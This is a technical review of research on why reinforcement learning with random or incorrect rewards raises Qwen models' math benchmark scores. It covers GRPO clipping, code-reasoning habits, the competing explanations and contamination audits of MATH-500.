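Some of these rewards carry more information than others. A majority vote is often right, so it works as a slightly faulty answer key. The format reward doesn't depend on the mathematics, but it trains the model to put its answer where the grader checks, which may account for part of the gain from this reward.

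Even rewarding wrong answers may teach the model something. If the correct answer to a question is 12 but the model's most common answer is 15, the program rewards 15 and gives nothing for 12. Shao and colleagues suggest that many such wrong answers are close to the right one, so the program rewards a lot of correct reasoning along with the final error. To earn the reward, an answer must also be complete and readable enough for the program to match it.

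None of this applies to the random reward. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and training makes those less likely. Averaged over the coin tosses, every answer's advantage is zero, so the gain isn't explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct. Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping rule, but Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation.

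Changing the probability of a reward made little difference to the model's final accuracy. The researchers also tried probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one group of 16 answers per step contains any reward. In such a group, the rewarded answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each. With a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and the model didn't change. Random rewards therefore improved accuracy only when they varied.

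The random reward took longer to work than the other rewards, which produced most of their gains within 50 steps. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it had little effect for the first 100 steps and added only 4.9 points on AMC competition problems.

On AIME 2024, the correct reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after all the models in the study were released, the correct reward raised the score clearly more than the other rewards, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

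Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining. Contamination would produce the same pattern, and hidden distillation explains it less well. However, each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and Shao and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about two points.

The apparent size of these gains also depends on the starting score, which varies a lot with the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have questioned the paper's figures by comparing them with official and standardised evaluations.

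### Llama, OLMo and tasks outside mathematics

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and both improved clearly with every reward except the random one, whose effect was less reliable, especially for the smaller model. Two were OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which improved substantially only with correct rewards and changed little with spurious ones. The other four were Llama 3 models, which mostly failed to improve or got worse with spurious rewards.

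Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran a similar comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and got a similar result. Their scores on MATH-500 were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Correct | +30.2 points | +6.1 points |
| Majority vote | +28.6 points | +5.2 points |
| Random | +16.7 points | −5.7 points |
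| Incorrect | +16.2 points | −6.1 points |
| Format | +14.5 points | −1.0 points |

Llama gained only a fifth as much as Qwen even when the rewards were correct, so its weaker results are not limited to noisy rewards. The comparison is also uneven because the Qwen model is a base model, while the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned, which may have already produced some of the easy gains.

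Wu and colleagues argue that the effect of random or incorrect rewards depends on how good a model already is at the task, which they measure with pass@k. If so, the gains need not come from something special about Qwen, such as its teacher-written text. They tested Qwen and Llama on logic puzzles as well as mathematics. On one set of problems, which asks the solver to apply newly defined mathematical operations, Llama started at 60.4%. Random rewards raised its score by 8.8 points, and rewards for wrong answers raised it by 9.6. Qwen lost 12.5 points from random rewards on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

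Their rule doesn't always hold. Llama scored 86.4% on a set of counterfactual puzzles before the reward training. Random rewards then raised its score by only 0.8 points, and rewarding wrong answers lowered it by 3.2 points, though Llama had little room left to improve.

*Mirage or Method?* disagrees with *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which attributes the spurious gains mainly to leaked test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave the two models the first part of an operation puzzle, neither ever completed the rest word for word, yet both gained from random rewards on those puzzles. Leakage therefore can't be necessary for the effect, though it may still explain much of the gain on MATH-500.

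The effect also occurs outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could produce large gains on synthetic arithmetic in OLMo 2 once the model had entered mid-training.

General ability therefore remains a strong explanation. If spurious rewards work wherever a model is already competent, it may not matter whether that competence came from hidden distillation of a teacher's solutions or from human textbooks.

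### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues read the answers to find out what the worthless rewards were bringing out. Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python. The researchers call this code reasoning because the model had to predict the code's output without running it.

In one problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B must find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It states the distance formula, proposes computing the result in Python and writes a short program. It then predicts the program's output one token at a time, giving 10.816653826391969, before it returns to the algebra and correctly answers $3\sqrt{13}$.

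Answers with Python were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) During training, the share of answers with Python rose quickly to about 90% under the format, incorrect and majority-vote rewards. Under random rewards it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%. Under correct rewards it rose quickly and then gradually fell, as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take that decline as a sign that the model was learning something real from correct rewards.

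How much of the gain could the extra Python explain? If the two accuracies had stayed fixed and only the mixture had changed, the random-reward model would have scored

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%.$$

That is a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half the 21.4 points that the random reward produced. The calculation is crude because the problems the model first solved in words may differ from the ones it solved in Python.

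Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 problems into four groups by whether the model used Python before and after training, then calculated each group's share of the net gain in correct answers. Averaged over the rewards, problems where the model switched from natural language to Python accounted for 58.3% of the gain. Problems where it stayed in natural language accounted for 21.4%, those where it stayed in Python 11.6%, and those where it switched from Python to natural language 8.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share from switching to Python was 78.7%.

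The contrast was largest in the random-reward run. After 150 steps, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model had switched to Python, but fell 3.3 points on problems where it used Python both before and after training. The model apparently hadn't become better at code reasoning and was just using it more often.

That would be a poor strategy for most other models:

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python | Score when made to start with Python |
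|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% → 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | — | 3.0% | 3.0% → 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | None | — | 9.0% | 9.0% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | — | 36.8% | 36.8% → 15.2% |

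Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT (the instruction-tuned version of OLMo2-7B) almost always wrote Python and did worse when they used it. Qwen2.5-7B improved in reinforcement learning by no longer writing Python, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems where it switched from Python to natural language. So even within the Qwen family, training can make a model write either more Python or less.

### Encouraging Python and forbidding it

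So far this is a correlation. A model that switches to Python might also become tidier in other ways, and the tidiness might cause the improvement. Shao and colleagues therefore changed the amount of Python directly.

Their simplest intervention was to make each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The last column of the table gives the results. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved a lot without any training, and most of the others got worse. Qwen2.5-7B already used Python in most of its answers and got 39.9% of those right, so using Python in all of them should have lowered its score by only a few points. Its score fell by 19.4 points, so the added sentence must do more than change the method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose to 64.4%, a little above the accuracy of the Python answers it had been writing unprompted.

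The researchers then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for any answer that contained the word "python" and 0 for any other. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while other models gained little. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, rewarding a single word thus produced much of the improvement that rewarding correct answers does.

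The opposite intervention rewarded an answer only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If code reasoning fully explained the spurious gains, this should have eliminated them. The format reward did stop helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But with the incorrect reward, the model still improved as much as before on MATH-500, and by less than before on AMC and AIME. Correct rewards also continued to work.

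This test can't be run with a truly random reward, because refusing to reward Python makes the reward informative by discouraging a particular habit. The ban therefore can't isolate the random-reward case, which most needs explaining.

Banning Python helped some models that were bad at using it. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with either the format reward or the incorrect reward alone, but when the researchers added the ban, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

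Reinforcement learning can easily change at least one other habit. Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to repeating themselves, and answers with Python often avoid this. When Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer in which no string occurred more than ten times, both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models improved little or got worse. They present code reasoning as a case study, not as the whole explanation. The results of the ban support this, since the incorrect reward must have been bringing out something besides Python.

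Some of the gain from spurious rewards may come only from fixing a fault in the base model's output, its tendency to repeat itself. This also complicates the case for hidden distillation. A teacher's worked solutions might make a model good at number theory, but they aren't needed to explain why it does better when it stops looping.

### One training example, or no answer key

Two other methods had already produced large gains on Qwen with surprisingly little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied to fill each batch. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

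Another problem that worked well on its own concerns wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and the solver has to find the speed that gives a certain pressure. The answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.70$, but the answer key gives 12.8. The base model could already do every step before the cube root, and it wrote 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. The program therefore marked the model's usual, more accurate answer as wrong. The model learned to produce 12.8 within 100 training steps, yet it kept improving on the test problems for more than a thousand steps.

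One sail problem seems unlikely to teach a model geometry and number theory, and Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that base models already have considerable reasoning ability. They also find that fixing the format of answers may account for most of the gain from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full set. Adding a term that encourages varied output, with no reward for answers, raised the score by 27.4 points.

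Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on test questions without showing it the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded answers that agreed with it. They updated the vote with the model's latest answers as training went on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500.

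Shao and colleagues tried both methods on all their models. Both worked well on the Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did little for the rest. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when training on a single example. Depending on the example, Qwen2.5-7B gained between 17.9 and 24.4 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results ranged from a 2.2-point loss to a 0.6-point gain.

The failures outside Qwen may be partly due to how the researchers ran the tests. Shao and colleagues used the sail problem for every model, though Wang and colleagues had chosen it by watching a Qwen model train and thought other models might need other examples. Shao and colleagues also left out the term that encourages varied output. Such choices can matter a good deal even on Qwen. Their one-example run brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8%, while the model that Wang and colleagues had released scored 71.2%.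 Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The evidence for TTRL on other families is stronger. In a revision that responds to *Spurious Rewards*, Zuo and colleagues added more models, and all of them improved on MATH-500:

| Model | Before TTRL | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 61.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8% | 51.0% |
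| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 52.4% |

Wu and colleagues also gained 8.7 points from TTRL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 21.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. This isn't too surprising, since a majority vote is informative whenever a model's most common answer tends to be right. Success without an answer key is therefore not a sign of an unusual pretraining corpus. However, all five models in the table were instruction-tuned, so the results can't show how the corresponding base models would respond.

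### From code reasoning to a teacher model

These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning elicits abilities Qwen2.5-Math already has. A random reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, yet the model improves, largely by making more use of a method it had before training. The ICML lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* likewise explains that benchmark scores can go up without the model learning any new reasoning skill.

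To count as hidden distillation, the ability must also have come from a teacher. Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many code-assisted solutions in pretraining, but they don't say who wrote them. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, writes in Interconnects that he thinks the model may have trained on synthetic solutions made with tools. To produce these, a teacher model writes a solution that includes a program, a real interpreter runs the program, and the developer saves the text with the true output. A student trained on enough of this text would learn to write a believable result after a program, even if nothing had run it.

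The precision of the predicted outputs is one reason to believe this. The roughly sixteen correct digits of $\sqrt{117}$ look copied from an interpreter. According to Interconnects, OpenAI's much stronger o3 got about eight decimal places on the same kind of test without running code, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. But people also publish programs along with their output in tutorials, notebooks and forum answers. And since the distance problem comes from a public test set, the model's training data may have included these exact digits.

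The model also copes with changed numbers. When asked to write 999 in base six, it wrote a suitable program but predicted the output 4323 instead of 4343. The researchers then changed the number to 1000, 998 and 100, and the model used much the same program and got all three right. A model that was reciting a memorised answer would have done better on the original than on the variants. Lambert suspects that Qwen trained on copies of test questions with the numbers changed, which would be close to training on the test itself. Such copies would be synthetic, but a simple script could make them without a teacher. A model that had properly learned to convert between bases would also get the variants right.

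Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped writing Python when the researchers reworded the question as a story about someone who wants to count 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5. It treated the problem as base six and solved it correctly, and did the same with 998 objects. With 100 objects it again wrote no Python, but got the answer wrong. The choice of method therefore seems to depend more on the question's wording than on the mathematics, as it would if the corpus had paired Python solutions with questions in the style of MATH. This is probably the best clue to what the training text looked like, but it rests on three published examples and doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the solutions.

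All of the experiments with spurious rewards could have come out the same if human programmers had written every code-assisted solution in the Qwen2.5-Math corpus. Alibaba's disclosures don't establish who wrote those solutions. Large Qwen chat models wrote part of the corpus, but the main teacher was fine-tuned on solutions without Python, and Alibaba hasn't published the text. Lambert concedes that nobody can know for sure without the training data.

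Two comparisons in the results also suggest that a model's habits can't be inferred from its pretraining corpus alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same pretraining data, according to Shao and colleagues, yet the larger model wrote Python in 92.2% of its answers and the smaller one never did, so having the text in the corpus is evidently not enough to produce the habit. OLMo2-7B never wrote Python either, but its instruction-tuned version did in 98.0% of its answers, so a fairly short period of fine-tuning must have introduced the habit. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's pretraining and fine-tuning data, so researchers can look up the solutions and find out who wrote them, which they can't do for Qwen.

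## Theories of how random rewards can raise accuracy

On average, random rewards should leave a model where it started. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the answers that GRPO makes less likely. The advantages in a group always add up to zero and a coin toss treats every answer alike, so the expected advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\Big] = 0.$$

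Any batch of random rewards will favour some answers over others by chance, so training still changes the model. Changes with no consistent direction give no reason to expect higher accuracy, let alone the 21.4-point gain that Shao and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most explanations therefore propose a source of consistent direction, either in GRPO's clipping rule or in the model itself.

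### How clipping could favour existing habits

Clipping depends on $\rho$, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO stops raising a token's probability in a rewarded answer once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and stops lowering it in an unrewarded answer once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

Every ratio equals 1 when a batch is new. But Shao and colleagues made eight updates from each batch, each with a different eighth of the answers. The earlier updates changed the model, so some tokens' ratios had left the range before the program reached their answers.

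With random rewards, the advantage $A$ is independent of $\rho$. Let $m$ be the average of $A$ when negative values count as zero. Since $A$ has a mean of zero, its negative values contribute exactly $-m$. Shao and colleagues derive the average push on a token as

$$\begin{cases} +m\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon, \\ -m\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon, \end{cases}$$

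where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the token's probability fastest. Inside the range, rewarded and unrewarded answers cancel out. Above it, only the unrewarded answers still push, so the token tends to come back down. Below it, only the rewarded ones do, so the token tends to recover.

The width of the range depends on the token's old probability, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A token can rise by at most $\varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}$ before the average push turns downward. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 0.02 reaches this upper limit at 0.024, after a rise of less than half a percentage point. The upper limit has no effect on tokens that started above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$, because it would be greater than 1. For a token that started at 0.85, for example, the upper limit would be 1.02, but the lower limit still applies, and the average push is upward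 if the token falls below 0.68.

Shao and colleagues infer that, over many batches, training makes the model's most likely choices more likely and its rare ones rarer. If writing Python is one of the likely choices and Python answers are more often correct, accuracy rises even though the reward is unrelated to accuracy. The same shift would not help if the method a model uses most is a poor one, or if it uses no method more than others. They use this to explain why random rewards failed on Llama and OLMo.

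The account has some gaps. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from problems that it first answered in ordinary language and later answered in Python. Python was presumably the less likely choice on those problems, so a bias towards likelier choices should have made it rarer. The account holds only if the habit spread from problems where Python was already common. That is plausible, since the model uses the same parameters for every problem, but the derivation doesn't cover it. The gain in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is also hard to explain. That model almost always wrote Python and did worse when it used it, so random rewards should have hurt it, but Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 16.7 points.

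### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term from the code, used all 1,024 answers in a single update, or sampled only 128 answers per batch. The last two changes leave one update per batch, so every ratio stays at 1 and clipping never applies.

In the main comparison, which ran for about 650 steps, the model gained about 21 points and wrote more Python when trained with clipping. It did neither reliably without clipping. The average probability of the tokens in its answers also rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, as the researchers' theory predicts.

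The researchers then repeated the runs with different random seeds, which change the coin tosses and the sampled answers. The clipped runs improved consistently. When they deleted the clipping term, results varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy, but the average showed no meaningful gain. The runs with one update per batch were stable and showed little change in accuracy.

The flat runs are weaker evidence than they look because they made only an eighth as many updates. Their 650 steps contained as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps. Random rewards had been slow to work even with the full number of updates, so some of these runs may have stopped too early. The version with the term deleted kept the full number of updates, but its results were erratic.

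In June 2025, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a conjectured explanation and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) narrows down how clipping could have this effect. It proves that an expected clipped update with small enough steps leaves a model unchanged exactly when the unclipped one does. With random rewards, the expected unclipped update is zero for every model, so clipping can matter only through noise, after a finite batch has moved the model by chance. In the paper's experiments, reusing a batch shifted training slightly towards fewer distinct answers, but this happened with every method tested, so clipping may not be the cause.

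### How large the clipping effect is

Chen and colleagues replied in December 2025, in a paper that they published at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. They argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. For an answer of $L$ tokens with ratios $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_L$, they compare the unclipped objective with the correction that the upper limit makes to it:

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \rho_t A, \qquad C = \sum_{t:\,\rho_t > 1+\varepsilon} (1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A.$$

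When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. With that rate and settings like those of Shao and colleagues, their theorem gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|N|}{\mathbb{E}|C|} \ge 17.15.$$

In words, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction.

The inequality compares the sizes of the two parts but not their directions, so it doesn't settle the question. The larger part pushes in random directions that tend to cancel, while the correction may push the same way each time. The sum of $n$ independent random pushes grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, while the sum of $n$ steady ones grows as $n$. The total from a steady push about one seventeenth as large would therefore match the random total after about $17.15^2 \approx 294$ updates, and a 300-step run makes 2,400. The true correction could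 be smaller or less steady than that, but the bound alone can't rule out a correction large and steady enough to matter.

The theorem also assumes that the model gives every token at every position a probability of at least one in a million. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities. Lowering the minimum to one in ten million makes the bound negative, so it no longer guarantees anything.

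Chen and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence. In repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. They also tightened the clipping limit to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 regardless of the limit.

Both groups saw some unclipped runs reach high accuracy. Shao and colleagues attribute this to chance, while Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that the gains don't need clipping. Their results conflict on the clipped runs, which improved consistently in one study but not in the other. Chen and colleagues copied Shao and colleagues' training settings but say they did not copy the prompt, which they describe as lacking the usual instruction to put the answer in a box. However, Shao and colleagues list a default prompt that contains this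 instruction, so it is unclear why the results differ.

### Entropy and accuracy

Chen and colleagues do find that clipping has a regular effect on entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is. For a set of possible outputs $y$ with probabilities $\pi(y)$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\log \pi(y).$$

A model that chooses one method 65% of the time and another 35% of the time has an entropy of about 0.65. At 95% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.20.

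Under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The rise fits another of the paper's theorems, under which unclipped training should make a strongly lopsided model more varied. With two options, for example, entropy should rise on average if the more likely one has a probability above 82.4%. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training questions and found that the model was lopsided enough to meet the theorem's condition on 358 of them.

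The two groups agree that clipping concentrates a model on what it already tends to do. Chen and colleagues deny that concentration alone raises accuracy, since accuracy also improved in runs where entropy rose. They also trained the model on past AIME problems, which are harder than the DeepScaleR questions. Clipping again reduced entropy, but accuracy fluctuated and improved little over 20 passes through the data. On hard problems, the model's most likely answer is often wrong, so concentrating on it doesn't help.

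This is closer to Shao and colleagues' position than the dispute suggests, because they too expect concentration to help only when the model's habits are good. The AIME result also shows that the pretraining corpus can't determine the outcome alone, since the same model responded differently to random rewards when the problems became harder.

Chen and colleagues see clipping mainly as a safeguard against updates so large that training breaks down. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) similarly suggests, based on a test with partly wrong rewards on a small Llama model, that clipping may stabilize training. But it finds that clipping doesn't account for the gains from its method of correcting the rewards.

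### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation for the gains that doesn't depend on clipping. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. They measure the push towards correct answers by subtracting the group's average reward from each correct answer's reward and adding up the results. With accurate rewards, the total is $n(1 - n/G)$. With coin tosses it is usually lower, and the shortfall $\Delta$ is the damage. Its mean and variance are

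$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers rewarded, on average | Correct answers left unrewarded, on average | Push with accurate rewards | Average damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
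| 12 | 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The average damage is the same for a model with 12 correct answers as for one with four. The first model has fewer wrong answers rewarded, but more correct answers go unrewarded. Chen and colleagues prove that, for models that are right more than half the time, less of the damage comes from groups in which rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones. They conclude that stronger models are more likely to improve.

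The averages don't support that conclusion. In every row, the average damage equals the entire push that accurate rewards would have provided, so the average net push is zero. For example, in the group with 12 correct answers, if the coin rewards seven correct answers and one wrong one, the push towards correct answers is $7 - 12 \times \tfrac{8}{16} = 1$. If it rewards five correct answers and three wrong ones, the push is $5 - 6 = -1$. These outcomes are equally likely, so they cancel.

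The variance does help to explain one observation. Once a model is right more than half the time, the fluctuations shrink as it improves, and Chen and colleagues saw smoother training in models that started near 70% than in those near 50%. But a smoother run has no more reason to go up than down. (Experiments on training checkpoints, discussed later, also challenge this model.)

### Gains on Llama and QwQ models

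Chen and colleagues' experiments on other models are more persuasive than their theory. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on random rewards without clipping, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the updates became too large and accuracy collapsed. With clipping, the model also improved, and training stayed stable. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, made steady early gains when they trained it on past AIME problems, though the paper shows these gains only in a graph. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make similar gains.

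They take these results as evidence that the effect depends on a model's strength and isn't specific to Qwen-Math or caused by contamination. The small Qwen model failed to improve, which gives this view some support. If memorised test answers were enough, that model should have improved too, unless it had memorised fewer of them.

The evidence from outside Qwen is weaker. QwQ comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so only the Llama model belongs to a different family. One passage of the paper lists Llama among families with no reported contamination, but another describes both the model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The researchers also limited the model's answers to 8,192 tokens. Reasoning models often write long answers, so some of the gain may have come from finishing more answers within the limit.

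### Algorithms that stay flat under random rewards

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the gains to a fault in the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four methods. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, are designed to follow the gradient of expected reward, which is zero when rewards are random. RLoo compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. The other two were GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping rule.

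RLoo and REBEL raised the model's accuracy when rewards were accurate and left it unchanged when they were random. GRPO and PPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

The researchers also tested the algorithms without language, giving them a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic method without GRPO's shortcuts, did not. This is the bias that Shao and colleagues describe, and it appeared here without any pretraining or test problems to memorise.

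Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping and normalisation, the division by the standard deviation. Normalisation alone can't produce an average push, because normalised advantages still add up to zero in each group. Clipping, alone or combined with several updates per batch, is therefore the likelier cause. Chen and colleagues describe the objection as blaming evaluation artefacts as well as heuristics. They also point out that Oertell and colleagues used a different training set, a learning rate one fifth as high, batches half as large and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. These differences make it hard to compare the size of the gains across studies, but they explain less convincingly why accuracy changed with GRPO and stayed flat with RLoo within the same study.

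If random rewards can raise or lower accuracy depending on the seed, one successful run may be due to luck.

### The state of the dispute and hidden distillation

How random rewards can raise accuracy was still an open question in October 2026, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Suppose a program rewards wrong answers with probability $a$ and fails to reward correct ones with probability $b$. In the theory the paper reviews, the speed of learning is proportional to $1 - a - b$. If a fair coin decides each reward, this is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the model should learn nothing.

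Some experiments fit the theory well. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were accurate. With half the questions reversed, the model learned nothing. This result shows that an uninformative reward doesn't always help a Qwen model, although reversing half the questions isn't quite the same as tossing a coin for each answer.

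The review lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the model as competing explanations for the runs that break the rule. It concludes that the studies differ too much in their prompts, clipping and models to decide between these explanations. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the contamination explanation. It identifies network layers through which spurious rewards appear to switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had learned to solve.

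In all of these explanations, the result depends on the starting model's habits, memorised answers or accuracy, but not on who wrote the training text.

Under the clipping account, a teacher might matter because a model tends to write solutions in a more consistent style than thousands of people on a forum do. A student trained on the teacher's text may give certain phrases and methods such high probabilities that the upper clipping limit no longer restrains them. But human-written textbooks with a uniform style could have the same effect, and none of these studies measured the difference.

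Llama models generally got worse or failed to improve when Shao and colleagues trained them on random rewards, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its much larger R1 model, got better. Distillation may have made the difference, though in this case it was disclosed and came after pretraining. It also made the model much more accurate, so the higher starting accuracy alone could explain the gain. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same Llama model on human-written solutions until it also scored 65.6%, then giving it the same random rewards.

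## Audits for memorised test problems and understated starting scores

Contamination and understated starting scores could each explain Qwen's gains from reinforcement learning, even if the base models had not trained on teacher-written text. There is good evidence of both in the Qwen2.5 models, but both explanations are more closely connected to hidden distillation than they seem.

### Completing a problem from its opening words

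Outsiders can't search Qwen's unpublished training text for MATH-500 problems, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes an indirect test. The researchers cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and had the model continue it by always choosing the most probable next token. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly.

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers $n > 1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the first 40% of the problem's text, which ends before $2^{24}$ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then produced the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B completed the same opening with a different question about divisors.

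From the first 60% of each problem, the models completed these shares exactly:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5. Some endings are easy to guess, and Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 from 80% of the text. But if guessing explained Qwen's score on MATH-500, Qwen should have done about as well on the newer problems, and it didn't. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and added SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a control. From 80% of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed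 12.5% of SimpleQA and a Llama 3 model completed 19.9%, so Qwen isn't generally better at finishing questions. These results strongly suggest that Qwen2.5 trained on the text of many MATH-500 problems.

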